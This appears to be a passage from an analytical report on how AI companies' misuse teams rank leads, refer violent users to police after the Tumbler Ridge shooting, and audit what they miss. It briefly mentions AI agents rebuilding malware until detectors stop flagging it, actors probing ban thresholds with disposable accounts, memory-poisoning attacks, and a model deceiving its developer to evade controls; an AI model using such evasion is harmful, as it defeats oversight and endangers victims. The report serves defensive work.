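The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or their outcomes.

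### Should companies refer more cases?

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, written for a Canadian internet-law clinic, Danielle Giansante calls for AI companies to have a legal duty to report. They have no such duty in Canada, although banks must report transactions that suggest money laundering and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. She argues that companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong will tend to do nothing. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, similarly complains that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from the product.

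Diab thinks the comparison with banks and doctors fails. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's intentions, psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and they still find threats difficult to judge. An AI company has only what the user typed, and people often type violent things while they write crime novels, play games or complain about their bosses. A company that could be punished for missing a threat would report anything doubtful, and the police would have to sort through the reports.

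He also worries that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think sharing a dark thought could lead to a police visit. Some of them would have got useful advice, including advice to see a doctor. Nobody has good figures for how many people this would affect, so the problem is easy to ignore or exaggerate.

Michael Geist, another law professor, adds a privacy objection in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He argues that a reporting duty on chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, so companies would be monitoring almost everything people write. He accepts that, in hindsight, a referral would have been better, but he would judge OpenAI on whether it followed a sound process.

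It is harder than usual for OpenAI to argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen. But staff may also have argued for referrals in many other cases where no violence followed. If they did so in 500 cases and one user became a killer, their alarm in this case was much weaker evidence of danger than it now looks. OpenAI could settle this part of the argument by publishing the number of cases in which staff argued for a referral.

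Geist and Giansante agree that companies should disclose their standards. Geist would require them to publish their criteria and how many referrals they make each year, which would provide evidence for later debates about the threshold.

### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations and that 20 of those users later kill one person each.

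| | Strict standard | Looser standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 100 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Future killers among them | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Share of referred users who are dangerous | 8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The choice between the standards should be based on the last column. Under the looser standard, the team refers eight more killers and 1,592 more harmless people to the police. If the police can prevent one in five of the killings they are warned about, the extra referrals save 1.6 lives. At $10 million a life, that is worth $16 million, or about $10,000 for each additional harmless person referred. The looser standard is worth adopting if a false referral does less than about $10,000 of harm on average.

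A short, polite visit from a police officer probably does less than $10,000 of harm, the break-even point. But if one false referral in 50 led to weeks in jail, and the company valued that harm at $500,000, the expected harm from jail alone would be $10,000 per false referral. If the police could prevent only one killing in 20, the break-even point would fall to about $2,500. Tumbler Ridge is a reason to take this lower figure seriously, since the police there had already visited the home and removed guns. If each attack killed eight people, the break-even point would rise from $10,000 to about $80,000.

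The right threshold for referring a case depends heavily on how the police respond to referrals. A company doesn't control that response, but it can ask the police what they do. It might reasonably refer more cases to a force that sends a mental-health worker with the officer than to one that starts with an arrest.

The calculation leaves out people who stop confiding in chatbots, because most of them would never have been referred. It also assumes that a referral is the only alternative to a ban, but there are options in between. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Parents know far more about their child than a reviewer does, but an alert would not help if the parent is the intended victim.

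### The police have a queue too

Police and other authorities are also short of investigators, so referring a case to them doesn't remove the shortage. The longest experience of this comes from reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States.

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a drop partly due to companies bundling related reports.

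OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, which is over 300 times its rate of referrals for violence. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and the total includes follow-up reports, so it doesn't show how many offenders there were.

The two rates differ because an abuse image is itself illegal and software can often recognise it by matching its digital fingerprint, while a violent message usually isn't a crime, so a reviewer has to predict what the writer will do.

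Even with images, the police struggle to decide which reports to investigate first. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed officers, company staff and NCMEC employees for a study published in 2024. Officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports, but the researchers concluded that the deeper problem was choosing between them. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single image. Investigating one leads nowhere, while investigating the other uncovers a man who is abusing a child, and nothing in the reports shows which is which. Companies often left out useful details. Some didn't record whether an employee had looked at the file, and without that information the police may need a warrant to open it.

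Extra reports can make matters worse for an agency that can't sort them. Suppose a police unit has 100 reports, five of which involve a child in danger, and time to investigate ten. If it can't tell which five they are, it will find an average of 0.5 children in danger. If companies lower their thresholds and send 200 reports, six of which involve a child in danger, the average falls to 0.3, because only one of the 100 added reports involves a child in danger.

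So it matters a great deal that senders sort cases before reporting them. In November OpenAI released a new classifier for abuse images, which it estimated would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse, since 1 / 0.52 = 1.9. Reviewers at one partner company confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously uncatalogued abuse material. Classifiers for violent intent are unlikely to come close to that rate.

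Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported* proposes putting an independent commission of threat-assessment professionals between the companies and the police. The commission would receive the worst cases and decide what to do. Canada already has a similar system for banks, which report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that chooses what to pass on.

Diab objects that such a commission would still be working from fragments of conversation, which is true if it sees only what the company sends. A commission that could also ask the police and health services what they knew would have had both sets of information in the Tumbler Ridge case. It would need legal powers to see those records, which raises Geist's privacy objection again, and enough staff to avoid adding another delay.

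### What the law makes companies report

Two laws already require AI companies to report some incidents, but neither was written for cases like Tumbler Ridge. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. Developers must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents".

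In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether rules like these catch the incidents they should. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on the two laws and on rules from health, finance and other fields, and applied them in sequence to ten real incidents.

| Criterion | Question | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Tumbler Ridge fails here |
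| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude the field? | Military targeting systems fail here |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? | No proof of harm needed |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Thousands of users making sexual deepfakes become one case |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised kind, and severe? | The deepfakes pass here, once grouped |
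| 6. Spread | Does containing it take several countries? | Russian influence campaigns |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | The same campaigns |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape expose a flaw that others share? | A database left open by Moltbook, a platform for AI agents |

Five incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". One discarded incident was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, which most AI rules don't cover. Another was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

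The third, a "failed escalation of credible risk signal", was the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. The researchers' appendix lists it as number 1375 in the public AI Incident Database, which is the entry for OpenAI and the shooting. They discarded it because ChatGPT was a possible way to detect the attacker but, in their view, had not helped cause the attack.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the criteria are for deciding whether governments need to coordinate internationally. A local shooting might not require that, even if a company should have called the local police. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. If a court agrees, the case would meet the first criterion, but it would probably still not be rated "escalate" because the harm stayed in one town.

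But the case exposes a gap in the framework. All the later criteria apply only if AI helped cause the harm, so they don't cover a company that knew of a danger and didn't report it. SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered the case either. The researchers read the law's thresholds as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. At Tumbler Ridge, eight people died and about 25 were injured.

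### Four ways that reporting rules miss cases

Gomez and colleagues trace the missed cases to four habits in how people write the rules.

As they read SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. The exception they find is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The EU's categories also mostly require harm to have happened. A developer that sees its model help with a pathogen can't wait for proof of harm, because any harm would happen somewhere it can't see. Their third criterion therefore works like the health agencies' list of diseases that governments must always report.

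Judging each incident alone can understate the total harm. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour. One image might count as moderate harm, while millions of them are a serious problem. EU rules already require banks to add up related computer failures with the same cause, but SB 53 has no similar requirement.

The EU Act's threshold is hard to test. It covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a developer would first have to list those obligations and work out what a breach looks like in its own data. SB 53 sets clear numbers, but they are so high that a data breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them. The EU's bank rules are more useful, with triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting over 24 hours.

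A rule that waits for a single event will miss harm that doesn't start or stop on a particular day. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a rule that reacts to any harm would always be triggered. Researchers have suggested copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses rise above a set level.

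The test is limited evidence because the same people wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results. Other assessors might have decided differently. The original assessors were also inconsistent about severity, writing that the deepfakes reached the severe level when grouped, but also that the case didn't reach that level in any single category of harm. The four habits are more convincing than the scores, because readers can check the habits against the laws.

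### What to send, and who keeps the file

A misuse team can learn from the CyberTipline that a referral should help the receiver decide which cases to pursue. It should give the team's estimate of how likely the danger is, other possible explanations for what the user wrote, and the reasons for urgency. It should also include the model's replies, because a violent message looks very different when the police can see that a role-playing game led the user to write it, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer is arguing.

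The team also has to consider that a ban can stop it from seeing what the user does next. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar without telling the police, it stopped seeing what she wrote, or believed it had, and nobody else knew there was anything to watch. Leaving a dangerous person's account open so that investigators can read it would be hard to defend, since the model might help that person. So cases serious enough to ban for planned violence, but not serious enough to refer, need the most follow-up. In these cases, a team could search for new accounts every week for several months and ask a second reviewer to recheck the decision.

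The team still has work to do after a referral, as the failures before the Southport attack showed. The person responsible for the file should record who accepted the case, send on anything new, such as a second account, and ask after a month what the police found. The police may refuse to answer, but any answers they give help the team set its threshold using evidence instead of invented numbers.

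## Checking what the ranking misses

A team that asks the police what came of its referrals learns about those cases, but not about the leads it closed or never opened. It needs to know about those leads to judge whether its ranking works.

### Why a bad ranking can look good

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases him.

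Suppose a misuse team has 1,000 leads, investigates the top 100 and finds that 80 are real. The team has found 89% of all the real cases if the other 900 leads include 10 more, but only 21% if they include 300 more, and its records look the same either way.

A worse ranking can even lead to a higher share of investigations that find something. A team that always chose leads like A (the romance scam) and D (the influence network) would find something more than nine times in ten. A team that chose leads like B (the pathogen questions) would find nothing 99 times in 100, although by the earlier estimates each hour spent on B averts more harm.

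Retraining a model on the cases it selected can make this worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts every case that scores zero or higher, and all the cases it accepts turn out well. The training data never includes the rejected cases, which might correct the model. Its measured error shrinks as its scores become more extreme, so each retraining pushes them further.

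### How past finds steer future searches

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes. Its model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If she finds a crime, she adds a ball of the same colour, which makes her more likely to go back.

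If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each one gets settles at a random level that depends only on the starting balls. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets every patrol, but starting with 100 balls of each colour, it would take about 3.5 trillion balls for its share to reach 90%.

The feedback loop runs much faster when the areas' crime rates differ more and old records fade. In a simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, based on past drug-crime records and survey-based estimates of drug use, 1% of the accumulated records disappeared each day. Within 1,000 days, the higher-crime area got all the patrols, although its estimated share of the crime was 57%.

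Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the police hear about them no matter where they patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. But the researchers assume that residents report crime at its true rate, and tips to a misuse team are probably less complete.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding crime records from each area in proportion to how often police patrol it. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares, though the results were noisy. The correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go.

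A misuse team can make a similar correction by dividing the number of cases it finds by the hours it spends searching. If it found 45 cases in 900 hours on scams and five in 100 hours on AI-run hacking, it found one case per 20 hours in both areas. A team that looked only at the totals would conclude that scams were nine times as important. This correction doesn't work for a category that got no hours, which is another reason to reserve some time for unfamiliar leads.

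Watching known offenders more closely also distorts estimates of risk. In one model from *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (2026), the true risk was three times as high in one group as in another. Uneven detection made it appear 14 times as high, and more uneven detection made it appear 49 times as high. Accounts linked to earlier cases may therefore look far more dangerous than they are.

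### Reopening a random sample of closed leads

The most direct check is to reinvestigate a random sample of closed leads. If investigators chose which leads to reopen, they would pick the ones they already had doubts about. The reviewer should be someone who didn't close the lead and hasn't read the reason for closing it.

A team that checks some of its closed leads and finds no real threats may still have missed many. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they haven't seen yet. If none has occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If a team checks 200 closed leads and all are harmless, the rate of real threats could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, 200 harmless leads in a row would happen about 5% of the time.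 If the team has closed 20,000 leads, as many as 300 could be real.

To bring that limit down to 20 leads, the team would have to check 3,000 and find no real cases. At 15 minutes each, that would take 750 hours, compared with 50 hours for the sample of 200. Quick reviews also miss some real cases. If a 15-minute review recognises only 60% of them, the upper limit for the sample of 200 rises from 300 to 500.

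The team can get more from the same hours by sampling the dangerous categories more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 closed leads concern biology. A simple random sample of 200 would include about ten of them, and if none of the ten were real cases, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, or about 260 cases. If the team instead checked 150 biology leads and 50 others and found nothing, the limit for biology would fall to 20 cases. But the team would know much less about the other 19,000 leads, where the limit would be 1,140. The general rule in *Hidden Tails* (2026) is to collect outcomes where they remove the most uncertainty for the resources spent.

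A random sample of closed leads will probably miss a rare catastrophic case. If one closed lead in 20,000 came from somebody building a weapon, a random sample of 200 would have a 1% chance of including it. The sample also misses any misuse that no classifier or person noticed, because that activity never became a lead.

### Comparing two detection routes

A team with two separate ways of finding cases can estimate how many it has missed. Suppose its classifiers find 60 fraud operations, tips from banks reveal 50, and 20 are on both lists. The tips included a third of the operations the classifiers found. If they include a third of all operations, the total is 150. The team has seen 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 of them, so about 60 remain unseen.

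Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, used it with a charity's list of 754 deaths and 241 death certificates that mentioned homelessness. Only 27 deaths were on both lists, so the estimated total was 754 × 241 / 27, or about 6,730. The plausible range was wide, from 4,381 to 9,079, because the estimate depends heavily on those 27 deaths. In Italy, *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* showed that routine surveillance caught only about 14% of cases of a sudden paralysis that can be a sign of polio.

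The method requires the two routes to be independent and every case to have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Investigators must also match the lists correctly, and no cases can come or go in the meantime. Misuse teams will struggle to meet each of these conditions. The table shows the fraud example with different numbers of shared cases.

| Situation | Shared cases | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
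|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, correct matching | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| The team trained its classifiers on the banks' tips, so the lists overlap more | 40 | 75 | 5 |
| The team fails to recognise five shared cases | 15 | 200 | 105 |

Routes that depend on each other are the more dangerous problem, because they would lead the team to conclude wrongly that it had found nearly everything. Some dependence is likely, since loud, careless actors tend to show up through every route. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because two can't show whether they depend on each other.

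To keep the two routes independent, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) use a random sample as the second route in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. This would work for common misuse such as spam, but not for serious misuse that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, because a sample of 10,000 conversations would usually contain no cases.

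Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate is rough. In the fraud example, a standard uncertainty formula given by Doerfler and colleagues puts the total between about 110 and 185. The estimate also leaves out any kind of misuse that neither route can detect.

### Planting test cases

A team can use planted cases to find where in its process it misses real misuse. Colleagues outside the team create accounts that imitate misuse, and the investigators don't know which accounts they are.

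| Stage | Planted cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Created | 40 |
| A classifier flagged them | 30 |
| The team grouped the flags into a lead | 26 |
| An investigator took a first look | 11 |
| The investigator recognised the misuse | 9 |

The largest number of cases, 15 of the 40, are lost between grouping and the first look, where the ranking determines what gets looked at. A better classifier would recover at most the 10 cases lost at the start, and many of those would probably then be lost at the ranking step. The overall success rate was 23%, but with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%.

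The planted accounts need believable histories and payment records, or investigators will learn to spot them. One senior person should keep the list of planted accounts and stop any planted case before it reaches the police or another company. The test also takes up hours that investigators could spend on cases with real victims.

The main weakness of testing with planted misuse is that people can only plant what they have thought of. If the planters read the same threat reports as the people who build the classifiers, the team will do well on the test and may still miss a new method.

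### Replaying past cases

A replay tests the current ranking on old cases. The team picks a serious case, restores its records as they stood on a particular day, and places it among the other leads from that week. Someone who doesn't know the outcome then ranks them all. Martinuz and Ceravolo did much the same for software flaws, using each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication.

The hard part of testing a ranking on past cases is keeping later information out. A threat's risk score may have risen because of the investigation, so the team needs the score from before it began. If a language model does the ranking, its training data may include the case, so the team should use a model trained before the news came out or change the identifying details.

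When a team tests new criteria on past leads, the results for the other leads matter as much as the result for the famous case. OpenAI said its new criteria would have led to a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case, but that checks only one case, and a rule that referred everybody to the police would pass the same test. The company would also need to know how many harmless users the new criteria would have referred.

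Replays can only use cases that somebody eventually discovered, and there may be just a handful. If a team adjusts its rules until all five of its worst cases rank first, the ranking will fit those five but may not work as well for other threats.

### When raters disagree

All these checks depend on people judging whether a lead is real or serious, so the team should measure how much its raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of leads they judge the same way, but it can mislead when most leads are harmless. Suppose two investigators each choose ten of 100 leads to pursue, and only five leads are on both lists. They agree on 90 leads, because both chose five and neither chose 85. But they agree on only a third of the 15 leads that at least one of them chose.

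Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but handles several raters, missing ratings and ordered scores. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual alpha thresholds as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones. Both measures can look low when one answer dominates, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports percentage agreement.

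Experts don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability scale where 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they had different priorities. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the patient engaged.

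The same rater may also give different ratings at different times. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 59 users of CVSS, a severity score for software flaws, to rate the same flaws again after nine months, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Unclear questions in the scoring system explained more of the errors than the raters' lack of experience.

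The remedy depends on why raters disagree. If their scores vary at random, averaging three scores gives a steadier result. If one rater always treats violent fantasies as more serious than another does, the average is a compromise that nobody chose, and it changes with who is on shift. Managers then have to decide which view the team will follow.

The team can also check whether a disagreement between raters would change the ranking. If one rater puts lead B's probability at 1% and another puts it at 3%, the harm averted per hour is 0.075 by the first estimate and 0.225 by the second, which would move B from third place to first. A similar disagreement about lead D would leave it last. Even strong agreement doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate, since two investigators who read the same mistaken AI summary will probably agree.

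### Actors who learn the thresholds

Some actors test defences systematically. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If any product had, the agents rebuilt the malware until none of them flagged it.

An actor can test a misuse team's rules with disposable accounts. Suppose the team bans any account that collects a certain number of flags, somewhere between 1 and 100. An actor who could count his flags would find the number with about seven accounts by halving the range each time. Real actors see only refusals and bans, so they would need more accounts. Once they know the limit, they can spread their work over enough accounts to keep each one below it.

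Random checks make it much harder for an actor to avoid review by spreading activity across many accounts that each rank below the threshold. If the team checks a random 5% of these low-ranked accounts each week, there is an 87% chance in any week that it will check at least one of an actor's 40 accounts. The team can then use that account to trace the others. These checks can also supply part of the random sample that the team needs to test its ranking.

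A ranking is safer when it is based on behaviour that the actor can't give up. A thief who needs to move through a victim's network must still do so after Guru and colleagues have reported that this marks the most dangerous accounts, but he can easily change his working hours or send fewer messages per account.

A company gains little by publishing its exact thresholds, and doing so shows bad actors what to stay under. If it publishes the harms it looks for, its standard for calling the police and the number of cases at each stage, outsiders can find gaps and argue about the standard. Users also learn which conversations might be reported to the police. Some bad actors will use that information to word their requests more carefully, but they can already learn much of it by trial and error.

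### Why threat reports don't show how common a threat is

Published cases are a poor guide to what a team is missing, because companies choose the notable and novel ones. Suppose a company has 10 novel cases and 10,000 ordinary ones, and publishes half of the novel cases and one in 1,000 of the others. Its report will contain five novel cases and ten ordinary ones, so readers might conclude that a third of misuse is novel, when the true figure is 0.1%. They could correct for this if they knew what share of each kind the company published, but companies don't disclose it.

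Even large samples can have this problem. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied weren't a random sample, so although 69% of those actors used AI to develop attack capabilities, the share across all cyber misuse could be different.

The distortion can be large in cybersecurity reporting. *A tale of two cybers* analyses 629 reports that security companies published between 2009 and 2018. Only 13% discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and 4% focused on them. Companies preferred to report on unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resembled paying customers. In one 2016 phishing campaign by the Russian group APT28, civil society made up 36% of the targets, but only 15 of the 57 company reports on the group mentioned it. AI companies have different incentives, since they aren't mainly selling protection, but they also choose what to publish.

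Incident databases can miss threats too. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in AI applications with a ranking from 6,639 recorded incidents. Agreement was weak (kappa = 0.20), and the uncertainty range included zero, the level expected by chance. Experts ranked attacks that plant false information in an AI system's memory fourth of 20, but the incident data put them sixteenth because the threat was too new to have left many records. In other cases the experts may be wrong and the data right. Misinformation, for example, ranked second by incidents and thirteenth by expert vote. Public reports and databases can show that a threat exists and how it works, but a team needs its own samples to estimate how common it is.

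### Signs that a ranking is failing

If the same kinds of case top the list every week, they may be the most harmful, or the team may have better estimates for them. To find out, the team can recalculate the ranking using the high end of its harm estimates for unfamiliar leads. If lead E's harm were 43 units instead of 10, for instance, its harm averted per hour would rise from 0.12 to about 0.52. When the order depends that much on a guess, quickly checking the guess is more useful than investigating another familiar case.

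Another warning sign is that parked leads never reopen. Suppose a team has 400 parked leads, each with a 2% chance per quarter of meeting its condition for reopening. About eight should reopen each quarter, and the chance that none will is about 0.03%. If none do, probably nobody is watching for the conditions. The team can test this by planting an event that should reopen a lead.

A cluster of accounts just below a threshold suggests that actors have worked out where the threshold is. If the threshold is ten flags, and 60 accounts have nine while only four have ten, the team should look at the 60.

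The most serious sign that a ranking is missing threats is that outsiders keep finding the worst cases first. Some of this is normal, because a bank or WhatsApp can see victims that an AI company can't. For each serious case, the team should record who found it first and what the team's own records contained that day. If they contained nothing, the team needs better detection. If they contained a lead that somebody had closed, the ranking or the review was at fault. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's two accounts involved both problems.
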